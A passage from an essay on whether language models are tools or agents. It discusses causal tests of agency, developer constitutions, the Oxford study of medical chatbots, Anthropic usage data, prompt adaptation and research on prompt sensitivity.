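Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left (q = 0.1), the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25).

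A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do just as well in the original set-up, getting the cheese 70% of the time. After either change, it would still go right and would get the cheese only 30% of the time. We could not have identified the agent by watching the two mice before the change.

The method can also identify what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. Changes to the ice then give the mouse no reason to behave differently, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

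A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater whenever the room is cold, even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training adapts such a system to the effects of its actions, but its behaviour is fixed once training ends.

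One reason Kenton and colleagues give for their test working well on people is that we can tell a person in ordinary language that an action now has a different effect. We can tell a language model this too, even though its weights are fixed once people are using it, which seems to make it like a thermostat. For example, a chatbot told in its prompt that the reader's software can't read tables aloud will usually write a list instead.

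An AI agent can sometimes find out for itself that something is wrong. Suppose one is in charge of the rewired heater, and its context includes a log showing that the room got colder each time the heater came on. A capable model may well turn the heater off and report a fault.

Whether the model's behaviour has adapted in the required sense depends on how we describe its decision rule. If the rule is the whole calculation from context to output, it hasn't changed, and the log was only a new input. If the rule is what the model does when the room is cold, it has changed. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables, and how finely we divide them, can affect which agents the method finds. The test therefore has no single result for language models, but it does give AI agents a better claim than chatbots, because a chatbot usually has to rely on someone to describe the consequences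 of its answers, while an AI agent can observe the results of its own actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes adapting to such feedback in its definition of an agent.

### Why people turn tools into agents

If AI agents have the stronger claim, it matters that people keep building them. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tool AIs into agents, for two reasons. First, a system that has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step will lose out economically to one that acts by itself. Second, a system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database, so it should become more intelligent than one that only answers questions.

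*Tools want to become agents* adds a related argument. Suppose the owner of a very capable tool asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The economic half of Branwen's argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, says that companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The half about ability has a more mixed record. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, without choosing any data or taking any actions. But people pursuing goals wrote most of that text, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a regular part of training.

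Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, sometimes from an instruction of a sentence or two. The wrapper, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, automatically generates further prompts as the model works, so the user may have written only the first of many.

Suppose someone types "move our shop's payments to the new provider and make sure nothing breaks". The user has set the goal and one broad condition. The AI agent has to decide which files to change, what would count as breaking something, which tests would reveal it and when the job is finished. Two models could write different programs that both do what the user asked. The user can still reject the result, but the instruction determines much less of it than a request for one particular line of code would.

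The blogger thudfactor, in *With AI, are we automating?*, says that people who use models in this way think they are automating when they are actually delegating. An automated process that works can run unattended until something breaks. A person who delegates expects the other party to fill gaps in the instructions, and should also expect departures from them. Even apparently mechanical jobs such as translating and summarising involve judgement, which is why ordinary software did them badly. thudfactor still calls a language model a tool, though one unlike any other. People could have good reason to treat their work with a model as delegation whether or not it has goals.

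### What developers tell models to do with a request

Short instructions work partly because developers train models to fill in what the instructions leave out, and some developers publish the principles they use. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. According to *Claude's constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it in training to create examples and rank responses.

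The guidance that shapes a model's reply doesn't need to be in its context. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the published text has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of that model's published system prompt. Claude's reply to a four-word prompt therefore also reflects a document the user may never have heard of.

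Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. A model that follows this will keep the meeting's date when asked to shorten an invitation, even if the request didn't mention the date. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists the "principals" whose wishes count as Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The legal scholar Yuval Shany points out that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of the others. The model must also refuse some requests altogether, such as those for help making biological weapons.

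OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) gave each message a role, such as platform, developer or user, and used the roles to decide which instruction has priority in a conflict. ("Developer" there means a deployer, whoever builds an application with the model.) OpenAI also told the model to ask a clarifying question when a request was unclear. In the temperature example, the model did this on only some runs.

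Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in an article that Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) recommends, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate building codes. A contractor is plainly an agent, but refusing a request doesn't require agency, since many photocopiers are built to block copies of banknotes. Photocopier makers specify exactly which pattern the machine should detect, whereas Anthropic relies mostly on principles that the model has to apply to requests nobody listed in advance. A question about poisons might come from a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and the model has to use the context to work out a suitable response.

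These documents show what developers aim for, and a model may not live up to them. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. But the documents count against the premise that a model's purposes come from the person using it, since many come from the developer.

### Whose goals are they?

A defender of the tool view can use this as an objection. Anthropic wrote the constitution, a deployer wrote the system prompt and a user set the task. If all of the model's goals come from people, perhaps it is just an elaborate instrument through which several people act at once. OpenAI encourages this reading when it says that the assistant's objectives derive from the goals of different stakeholders.

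A goal can be someone's own even if it came from someone else. Parents may teach a child to be thrifty, and a hospital may give a new nurse the aim of preventing infections on a ward, but the grown child and the nurse still act for their own goals. Even a follower whom a cult has manipulated into raising money for it acts for a goal, although we may blame the cult more.

The reply doesn't show that the model's goals are its own, because people also choose the temperature on a thermostat. Unlike the thermostat, the nurse pursues the goal by choosing among methods the hospital never listed, noticing when one has stopped working, and weighing infection control against the patients' other needs. AI agents now do a fair amount of this when they write software. A chatbot answering a single question does less of it, because it usually finishes its answer before it can observe any consequences.

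A model still differs greatly from a nurse. A developer can retrain a model to pursue the opposite goal, which no hospital can do to its staff. And nothing seems to go badly for the model if it fails. Someone who thinks a goal belongs to a system only if succeeding or failing matters to that system will conclude that even the most capable AI agent is an instrument. That is a serious position, but it requires more of an agent than the ability to pursue a goal in changing circumstances, and its defenders need to argue for that further requirement.

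Others argue that no improvement in a model's abilities would be enough. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) holds that people project agency onto language models. On this account, making a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what one says and impose sanctions for it. People confer that standing on one another, so no behaviour by a model could prove that the model has it, and Fenoglio says this is deliberate. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a standing.

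This is a good reason to doubt that a model can make a promise or answer for breaking one, but a weaker reason to deny that it can have goals. A fox that learns to open a rubbish bin takes no part in giving and asking for reasons, but it still has the goal of getting food.

If agency requires only the flexible pursuit of a goal, as some accounts hold, then some AI agents are already agents to a degree, and a chatbot answering one question is at best a borderline case. An AI agent can also be an instrument, just as a police dog can be both.

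## How far the user's information and skill decide the result

Defenders of the tool view are right that a model can do far better for one person than for another. Researchers can test how much the person matters by having different people use the same model, or by giving the same prompts to different models. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can agree beforehand on what counts as a good answer.

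### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying, so participants had to decide what mattered.

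The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key. Most people did two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

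The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and put the same questions to them directly, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
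| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Every group with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high in the control group as in the chatbot groups combined. The four groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. They chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

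So the participants had access to a model that could almost always name a relevant condition, but for that task it helped them less than their usual sources would have.

### What was lost in asking and in reading

The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 cases, and the participants then did so in at most 34. The number of right answers therefore fell by about 26 in the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the model's replies and the participant's final answer.

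The loss in reading was also proportionally larger. About 72% of the right answers remained in the conversations, but participants passed on only about half of those they received. The true share may be lower, because some participants probably named a condition they already had in mind.

The tool view would predict part of the loss that occurs when users ask a model for help. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each pairing of a model and a scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One seems to have held back information to test the model's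 suggestions against it later.

But users account for only part of the loss. When questioning the models directly, the researchers asked for every relevant condition. A worried person may ask only what to do, and a reasonable reply to that can leave out the diagnosis. The models also made mistakes with information they did have. One reply was mostly about Saudi Arabia, which the user had mentioned but which was not central to the illness. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and advised the user to call the Australian emergency line. More information did not always help either. In two conversations, the model first suggested a right condition, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

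In the scenario about the student's headache, the correct diagnosis was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. However, only the person who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. The omission may have made the difference, or it may have been chance, since each message got only one reply. Even without that detail, the other message contained enough to worry a doctor, who would have asked when the headache began.

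Poor prompts are less likely to explain the mistakes participants made when reading the models' answers, because the right answer was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were in the answer key. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were in the key. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little. This is not surprising, since someone who could tell gallstones from indigestion would have had less need to ask. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

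This weakens the premise that a person can check an output before relying on it. The participants could reject any suggestion, but they had no good way of knowing which ones to reject. Some did catch mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by kidney stones, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, and the participant guided it to the right conclusion.

A better user could have closed most of the gap in naming conditions, but not in deciding what to do. Even when given the full text of the scenarios, which doctors had written, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases on average. Participants could not have given the models more information about their symptoms than that text contained.

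### Newer models and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether this would help real users. Their caution was reasonable, because a model's scores on medical exam questions had largely failed to predict how well people did when using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

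They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The real people did no better than usual on the scenarios where the simulated patients did well.

Later studies have tested newer models, but with different designs. *MedPI* (2026), for example, uses AI-simulated patients. It reports that GPT-5 did comparatively well on core medical skills but fell far short of what safe use would require. The simulated patients resisted personal questions from a model that had built no rapport, and when they revealed some facts depended on how trustworthy the model seemed. If real patients do the same, then what a user types depends partly on how the model behaves, so we can't treat it simply as the user's contribution.

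### What Anthropic's data show about skill

In *Economic primitives*, a January report, Anthropic (2026) looked for the effects of skill in ordinary use of Claude by analysing a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education someone would need to understand the prompts and the responses, and Anthropic averaged these estimates by country and by US state. On a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, the two averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states.

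Anthropic suggests that how people prompt the model determines how effective it can be, but the data support a weaker claim, because reading level doesn't measure quality. A question about tax law needs harder words than one about a birthday party, and so does its answer, even if both answers are equally good. In Anthropic's figures, prompts and responses about software both required about 13.8 years of education to understand, compared with 9.1 to 9.4 years for everyday personal tasks. But Claude judged 78% of the personal conversations successful, compared with 61% of those about software.

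The comparison between countries also doesn't support the idea that sophisticated prompts get better results. Countries whose prompts required more education had lower success rates, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, educated people attempt harder tasks. Little can be inferred about any one prompt from national averages. A country with many programmers will have high averages for both prompts and responses, even if a programmer who used simpler words would have got an equally good answer.

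How closely a response matches the prompt also depends on the developer and deployer. Anthropic points out that a system prompt could include an instruction to always use language that a middle school pupil could understand. The user's vocabulary would then affect the reply's reading level much less.

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the experienced users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. To check whether experienced users just brought easier tasks, Anthropic then compared people within the same narrow type of task, such as analysing and valuing a particular company, and the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

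The experienced users were also more likely to work through a task in several rounds and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. These habits might explain their success.

These figures are fairly good evidence that more experienced users get better results, and weaker evidence that experience is the cause. People who got little from Claude may have stopped using it within six months, and early users may have been more skilled to begin with. Claude also judged success from the conversation alone, so its ratings don't account for later failures, such as a program crashing the next day.

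Even if practice explains the whole difference, the effect is modest. In the November data, Claude judged 67% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer site successful. If that rate still held, a gain of 4 points would prevent only about one failure in eight.

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) found a pattern that resembles the Oxford participants' trouble with reading answers. It examined 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Some users may have checked the output elsewhere, for example by running the program, which the conversation wouldn't show.

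### A better model or better prompts?

When a new model gets better results, part of the improvement may come from users learning to write better prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, devised a way to separate this effect from the improvement in the model itself. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a picture with an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3. Participants had to make at least ten attempts within 25 minutes, knowing that the generator kept no memory of earlier ones, and the best fifth earned a large bonus. The final analysis included 1,893 people.

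Software scored how similar each generated picture was to the target. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, the researchers generated ten for every prompt and averaged the scores.

People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average score, the total gain divides into two parts:

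Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

The first bracket is the gain from changing the model while keeping the prompts fixed, and the second is the gain from changing the prompts while keeping the model fixed. The total gain was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The better model contributed 0.0084 of it (51%) and the better prompts 0.0079 (48%), with the remainder due to rounding.

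There is no single correct figure for the user's share of the gain, because it depends on whether we change the model or the prompts first. If we change the model first, users seem to matter about as much as the model. Jahani and colleagues also ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, where those prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If we change the prompts first, they account for about 12% of the gain and the model for about 88%. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail.

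Some participants used DALL-E 3 with a default feature that has GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. They didn't know about the rewriting and couldn't see the new text. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain from using DALL-E 3, because the task was to copy a picture as closely as possible and GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning.

Jahani and colleagues also give a simple mathematical account of how skill and model quality interact. They set the quality of the result at Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. Each unit of effort has a cost k. A user who stops when further effort is no longer worthwhile reaches a quality of

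Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k is 0.05, and compare a user whose skill is 0.5 with one whose skill is 1. With a weak model (θ = 0.25), they reach a quality of 0.60 and 0.80. With a strong model (θ = 1), they reach 0.90 and 0.95, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. In the experiment, the lower-scoring participants gained somewhat more from the newer model, which fits this prediction. But the formula puts a fixed ceiling on quality, and in practice people with a stronger model may move on to harder tasks, where skill could matter as much as before.

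The figures are out of date, since they describe one pair of image generators in one week of 2023. Detailed description also probably helps more with copying a picture than with most other requests.

### Models that outperform the people using them

A model's output can also be better than anything its user could have produced or even recognised as right. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In one, radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better with an AI system than without it, and the system alone did better. In the other, doctors with a language model's help were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and the model alone did better than both groups.

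Taking away a trained doctor made the results better here, when it should have made them worse if a model were only as good as its user. The models still depended on people to take the X-rays and write up the cases, but not on the skill of the person consulting them.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center have since tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases that included real emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care.

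A defender of the tool view can reply that tools are supposed to outperform people. A crane lifts far more than its operator could, and it isn't an agent. These results don't show that models are agents either. But they do show that "only as good as its user" is false if it means that a user's own ability limits the quality of the output. The defender can still make the weaker claim that a user who leaves out something important will often get a worse result.

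### Systems that ask for what they need

Even the modest claim weakens when the system can ask for what the user left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading account and a description a doctor could use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 cases. Patients don't need to know which of their symptoms matter, because finding out is part of the doctor's job.

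Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that does some of this work. The system starts with only the patient's initial complaint. Several AI agents then act as doctors. One asks questions, another orders tests and another challenges the others' conclusions, until the group settles on a diagnosis.

The researchers tested Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the system's accuracy as 83.2%, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the system was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the doctors. Specialists, who would normally handle the difficult cases, did not take part.

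Much of this performance comes from the underlying models. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-5 got 78.9% of the difficult cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, and MAI-DxO added only about four points. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. But a weaker model doesn't always gain more. GPT-5.5 went from 72% to almost 87%, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports, and on the emergency cases MAI-DxO made almost no difference to either OpenAI model. Where it did help, the improvement came from Microsoft's design, not from any extra skill of the user's.

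However, *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO questioned another AI agent, which looked up the answers in existing records, rather than real patients. Real patients can forget when a headache began or misunderstand a question. The Oxford simulations suggest that this difference matters a great deal, since simulated patients did much better than real ones. The researchers also scored MAI-DxO's own diagnosis, so no patient had to pick the right condition out of its replies, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

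Google tested its chatbot AMIE with patients who had booked urgent primary care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that, across 98 patients, the supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, although they found one hallucination and added clinical clarifications in five cases. Each patient then saw a doctor, so the study can't show how well they would have done with AMIE's answers alone.

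Models, too, can lack the skill of asking good questions. Google DeepMind tested another system, its "AI co-clinician", in 120 simulated video consultations with doctors acting as the patients. Experienced doctors still did better, especially at identifying critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

General-purpose chatbots ask for missing information less consistently. In the Oxford sample, which used 2024 models, participants added symptoms later in only 7 of the 16 conversations that began with partial information, and some did so without being asked. How often a current model asks depends heavily on its set-up. AMIE asks because Google built it to take a history, while the model in the temperature example asked on only some runs.

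Users can tell a model to ask more questions, but few seem to give instructions of this kind. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* found that people told Claude how to interact with them in only 30% of the conversations examined.

A model that always asked would also be a nuisance. Suppose a request has two plausible meanings and the model's first guess is right 90% of the time. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, the user loses one minute on average when the model guesses, so a question that takes half a minute to answer is worth asking. If a wrong guess wastes only two minutes, the average loss is 12 seconds, and the question takes longer than it saves. If a user describes a headache that could be a brain haemorrhage, a wrong guess might be fatal, so it is worth asking when the pain began even if the cause is almost certainly harmless.

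## What changes when only the wording changes

Participants in the Oxford study often left out facts that the model needed. But even when a user includes every fact, two prompts that mean the same thing can get different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It is a bigger problem for the tool view than missing facts, because we can expect a patient to say where the pain is, but we can't expect anyone to know in advance that "list the likely causes" will work and "what could be causing this?" won't.

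### How researchers measure it

To measure the effect of wording, researchers take a task with known answers, write several prompts for it that mean the same thing, and compare the model's scores. They usually report either the gap between the best and worst scores or the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical wording's score lies from the average.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested several models on a small benchmark, using the original wording of each request and ten paraphrases that researchers wrote from GPT-4 drafts. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.86% when only its best result for each request counted and 9.38% when only its worst did, a gap of about 45 points. The much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat had a gap of about 38 points, so the larger model was no more consistent.

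This method makes the gap look as large as possible, because it picks the best and worst wording separately for each request. There may be no single style of prompt that would have scored 54.86% across all the requests. Picking extremes can also make chance variation look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, however the user words it. Among eleven answers, at least one will almost certainly be right and at least one wrong, so the gap will be 100 points even though the wording had no effect.

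Layout can also change a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites earlier work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that found gaps of up to 76 points between formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters. Benchmark prompts, unlike most prompts ordinary users write, often include a few worked examples before the question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separated these examples, trying 30 characters on a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to science. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so most characters worked fairly well and a few worked very badly.

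### Right answers marked wrong

Some of this sensitivity came from how answers were scored. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options instead of reading its answer. On open questions, they used software that looked for the answer in a fixed form. Such software marks "myocardial infarction" wrong if the answer key has "heart attack". Rewording a prompt can therefore change a model's score by changing how it phrases its answer, without making the answer any worse.

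Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much this matters. They gave seven models six sets of questions, each in 12 wordings. Where they could, they scored the results both with the usual automatic method and with a second language model, which received the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

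On a set of science questions, the usual method gave Google's Gemma 2 scores from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point and the average was about 90%. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with agreement rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means that every wording puts the models in the same order. On mathematics problems, where the usual software could already recognise two equal expressions, scores varied little with the wording under either method.

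A model acting as judge has its own prompt, so its judgments can also depend on wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 prompts for judges and finds that features such as length and choice of verb explained agreement between judges no better than a random grouping of the prompts. Following a rule about phrasing is therefore not enough to get a reliable judge. But Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a second judge, and people who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the first judge.

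The same check by people shows that a steady total can hide changes in individual answers. It covered 50 questions from each set, each asked in all 12 wordings. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. On the hardest science set, 48% were mixed. A question counts as mixed even if only one of its 12 answers differs from the rest, so 27% is not the chance that a given rewording makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. But gains on some questions were cancelling out losses on others. This matters less to someone comparing models over hundreds of questions than to a user who has only one.

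In Sadrieh's tests of four models, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from how the phrasing interacted with the example, and on some tasks the figure was over 70%. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example. Users can't learn much from a phrasing that worked once, because it may do worse on the next question.

### Tests of newer models

Several studies from 2026 report that sensitivity is still high, but some of them changed more than the wording. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code and stories, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in ten ways, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had steadier ones. The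 line that best fits the data is

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

An instruction whose versions have a standard deviation of 5 points would average about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would average about 72. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law. Some of the pattern arises because the scale stops at 100, so answers that average 95 have little room to vary upwards.

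The study also gives little evidence about pure rewording. Only four of the ten rewrites were limited to rephrasing the instruction or changing its style. The others added irrelevant trivia, put in typing errors or made the instruction vaguer, and a vaguer instruction is a different request. The judge received all eleven answers together, with instructions to score even subtly different answers differently, which builds some spread into the results. Each prompt seems to have got only one answer, so the figures mix the effect of wording with run-to-run variation.

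Xie and colleagues then added technical terms and explicit directions to the prompts. For code, the average score rose from 77 to 83 and the standard deviation fell from 13 to 8. For creative writing, scores varied less, but the average fell from 79 to 73. The new prompts also contain more information. In one example, the original asks for a function that sorts a list, and the improved version specifies the Quicksort method. The results support the common advice to give clear instructions, but they aren't evidence about synonyms.

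Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used problems where researchers can check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Each problem contains a short Python program and an input, and the model has to predict the output. In one test, they rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or adding lines that have no effect. In another, they only renamed the variables, with names drawn at random from real projects. They ran the altered programs to confirm that the outputs had not changed. They also tried the original programs with new inputs, which changes the problem itself.

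| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Code rewritten, same behaviour | 76.4% | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| Variables renamed | 75.8% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| New inputs (a different question) | 79.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original problems. When only the form of the code changed, GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points and Gemini lost less than four. Both models received the same problems, so the difference in sensitivity came from the models, not the user.

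GPT-5.2's scores on the altered problems are also very close to one another. Its score fell to 76.2% even on the original code and inputs when the researchers added instructions about errors and data types to the prompt. The model may have scored 99% because it was familiar with the problems exactly as published, and its real ability at this task may be nearer 76%. These scores aren't enough to tell, but if this is right, the rewriting revealed a weakness the model already had.

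The added instructions did help with programs that crash, which the original prompt didn't cover. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in only 15% of these cases with the original prompt and in 81% with the new one. A user could reasonably have foreseen the need for instructions about crashes, unlike the effect of renaming a variable.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports less worrying results than its title suggests. It tested five older language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on about 100 multiple-choice medical questions. Accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, and by less when only individual terms did. The larger drop is about four questions in a hundred, though Alkaeed calls such unpredictability unacceptable. Some of the rewrites also changed the meaning of the question. One replaced "auscultation", which means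 listening to the body, with "stethoscope". In the most troubling example, the diagnosis changed from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs after the question was reordered. We can't tell from a single pair of answers whether the wording or chance made the difference, and the same is true of the opposite advice that two Oxford participants received.

### A hidden choice between two rules

Riasat (2026, *When Stability Fails*) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes whose activity might differ between lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. The prompt asked for the 20 genes most likely to show a real difference. Each model gave almost the same list in ten runs of the same prompt. With a second wording, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini kept 3 and Claude kept all 20. Riasat suggests that wording may act as an "implicit decision variable", affecting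 the result without the user noticing.

However, the two prompts also differed in meaning, which may be why Gemini's list changed. The first asked the model to consider both the size of each difference and the strength of the statistical evidence. The second told it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties.

Claude was perfectly consistent, but its answers were poor. When it received a prompt almost identical to the first one, none of the genes it chose were in the reference list, and in another ranking test it produced 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. A model that ignored its prompt would have no prompt sensitivity, so low sensitivity is only desirable if the answers are right.

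The study still illustrates the risk that a biologist who thinks the two instructions are interchangeable will choose a ranking rule without noticing. The biologist controls that choice and would notice it by reading the prompt carefully.

Results can vary much less when researchers check their reworded prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living subject or to an object, which is a matter of priorities rather than accuracy. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in behaviour on the 262 rewrites that passed.

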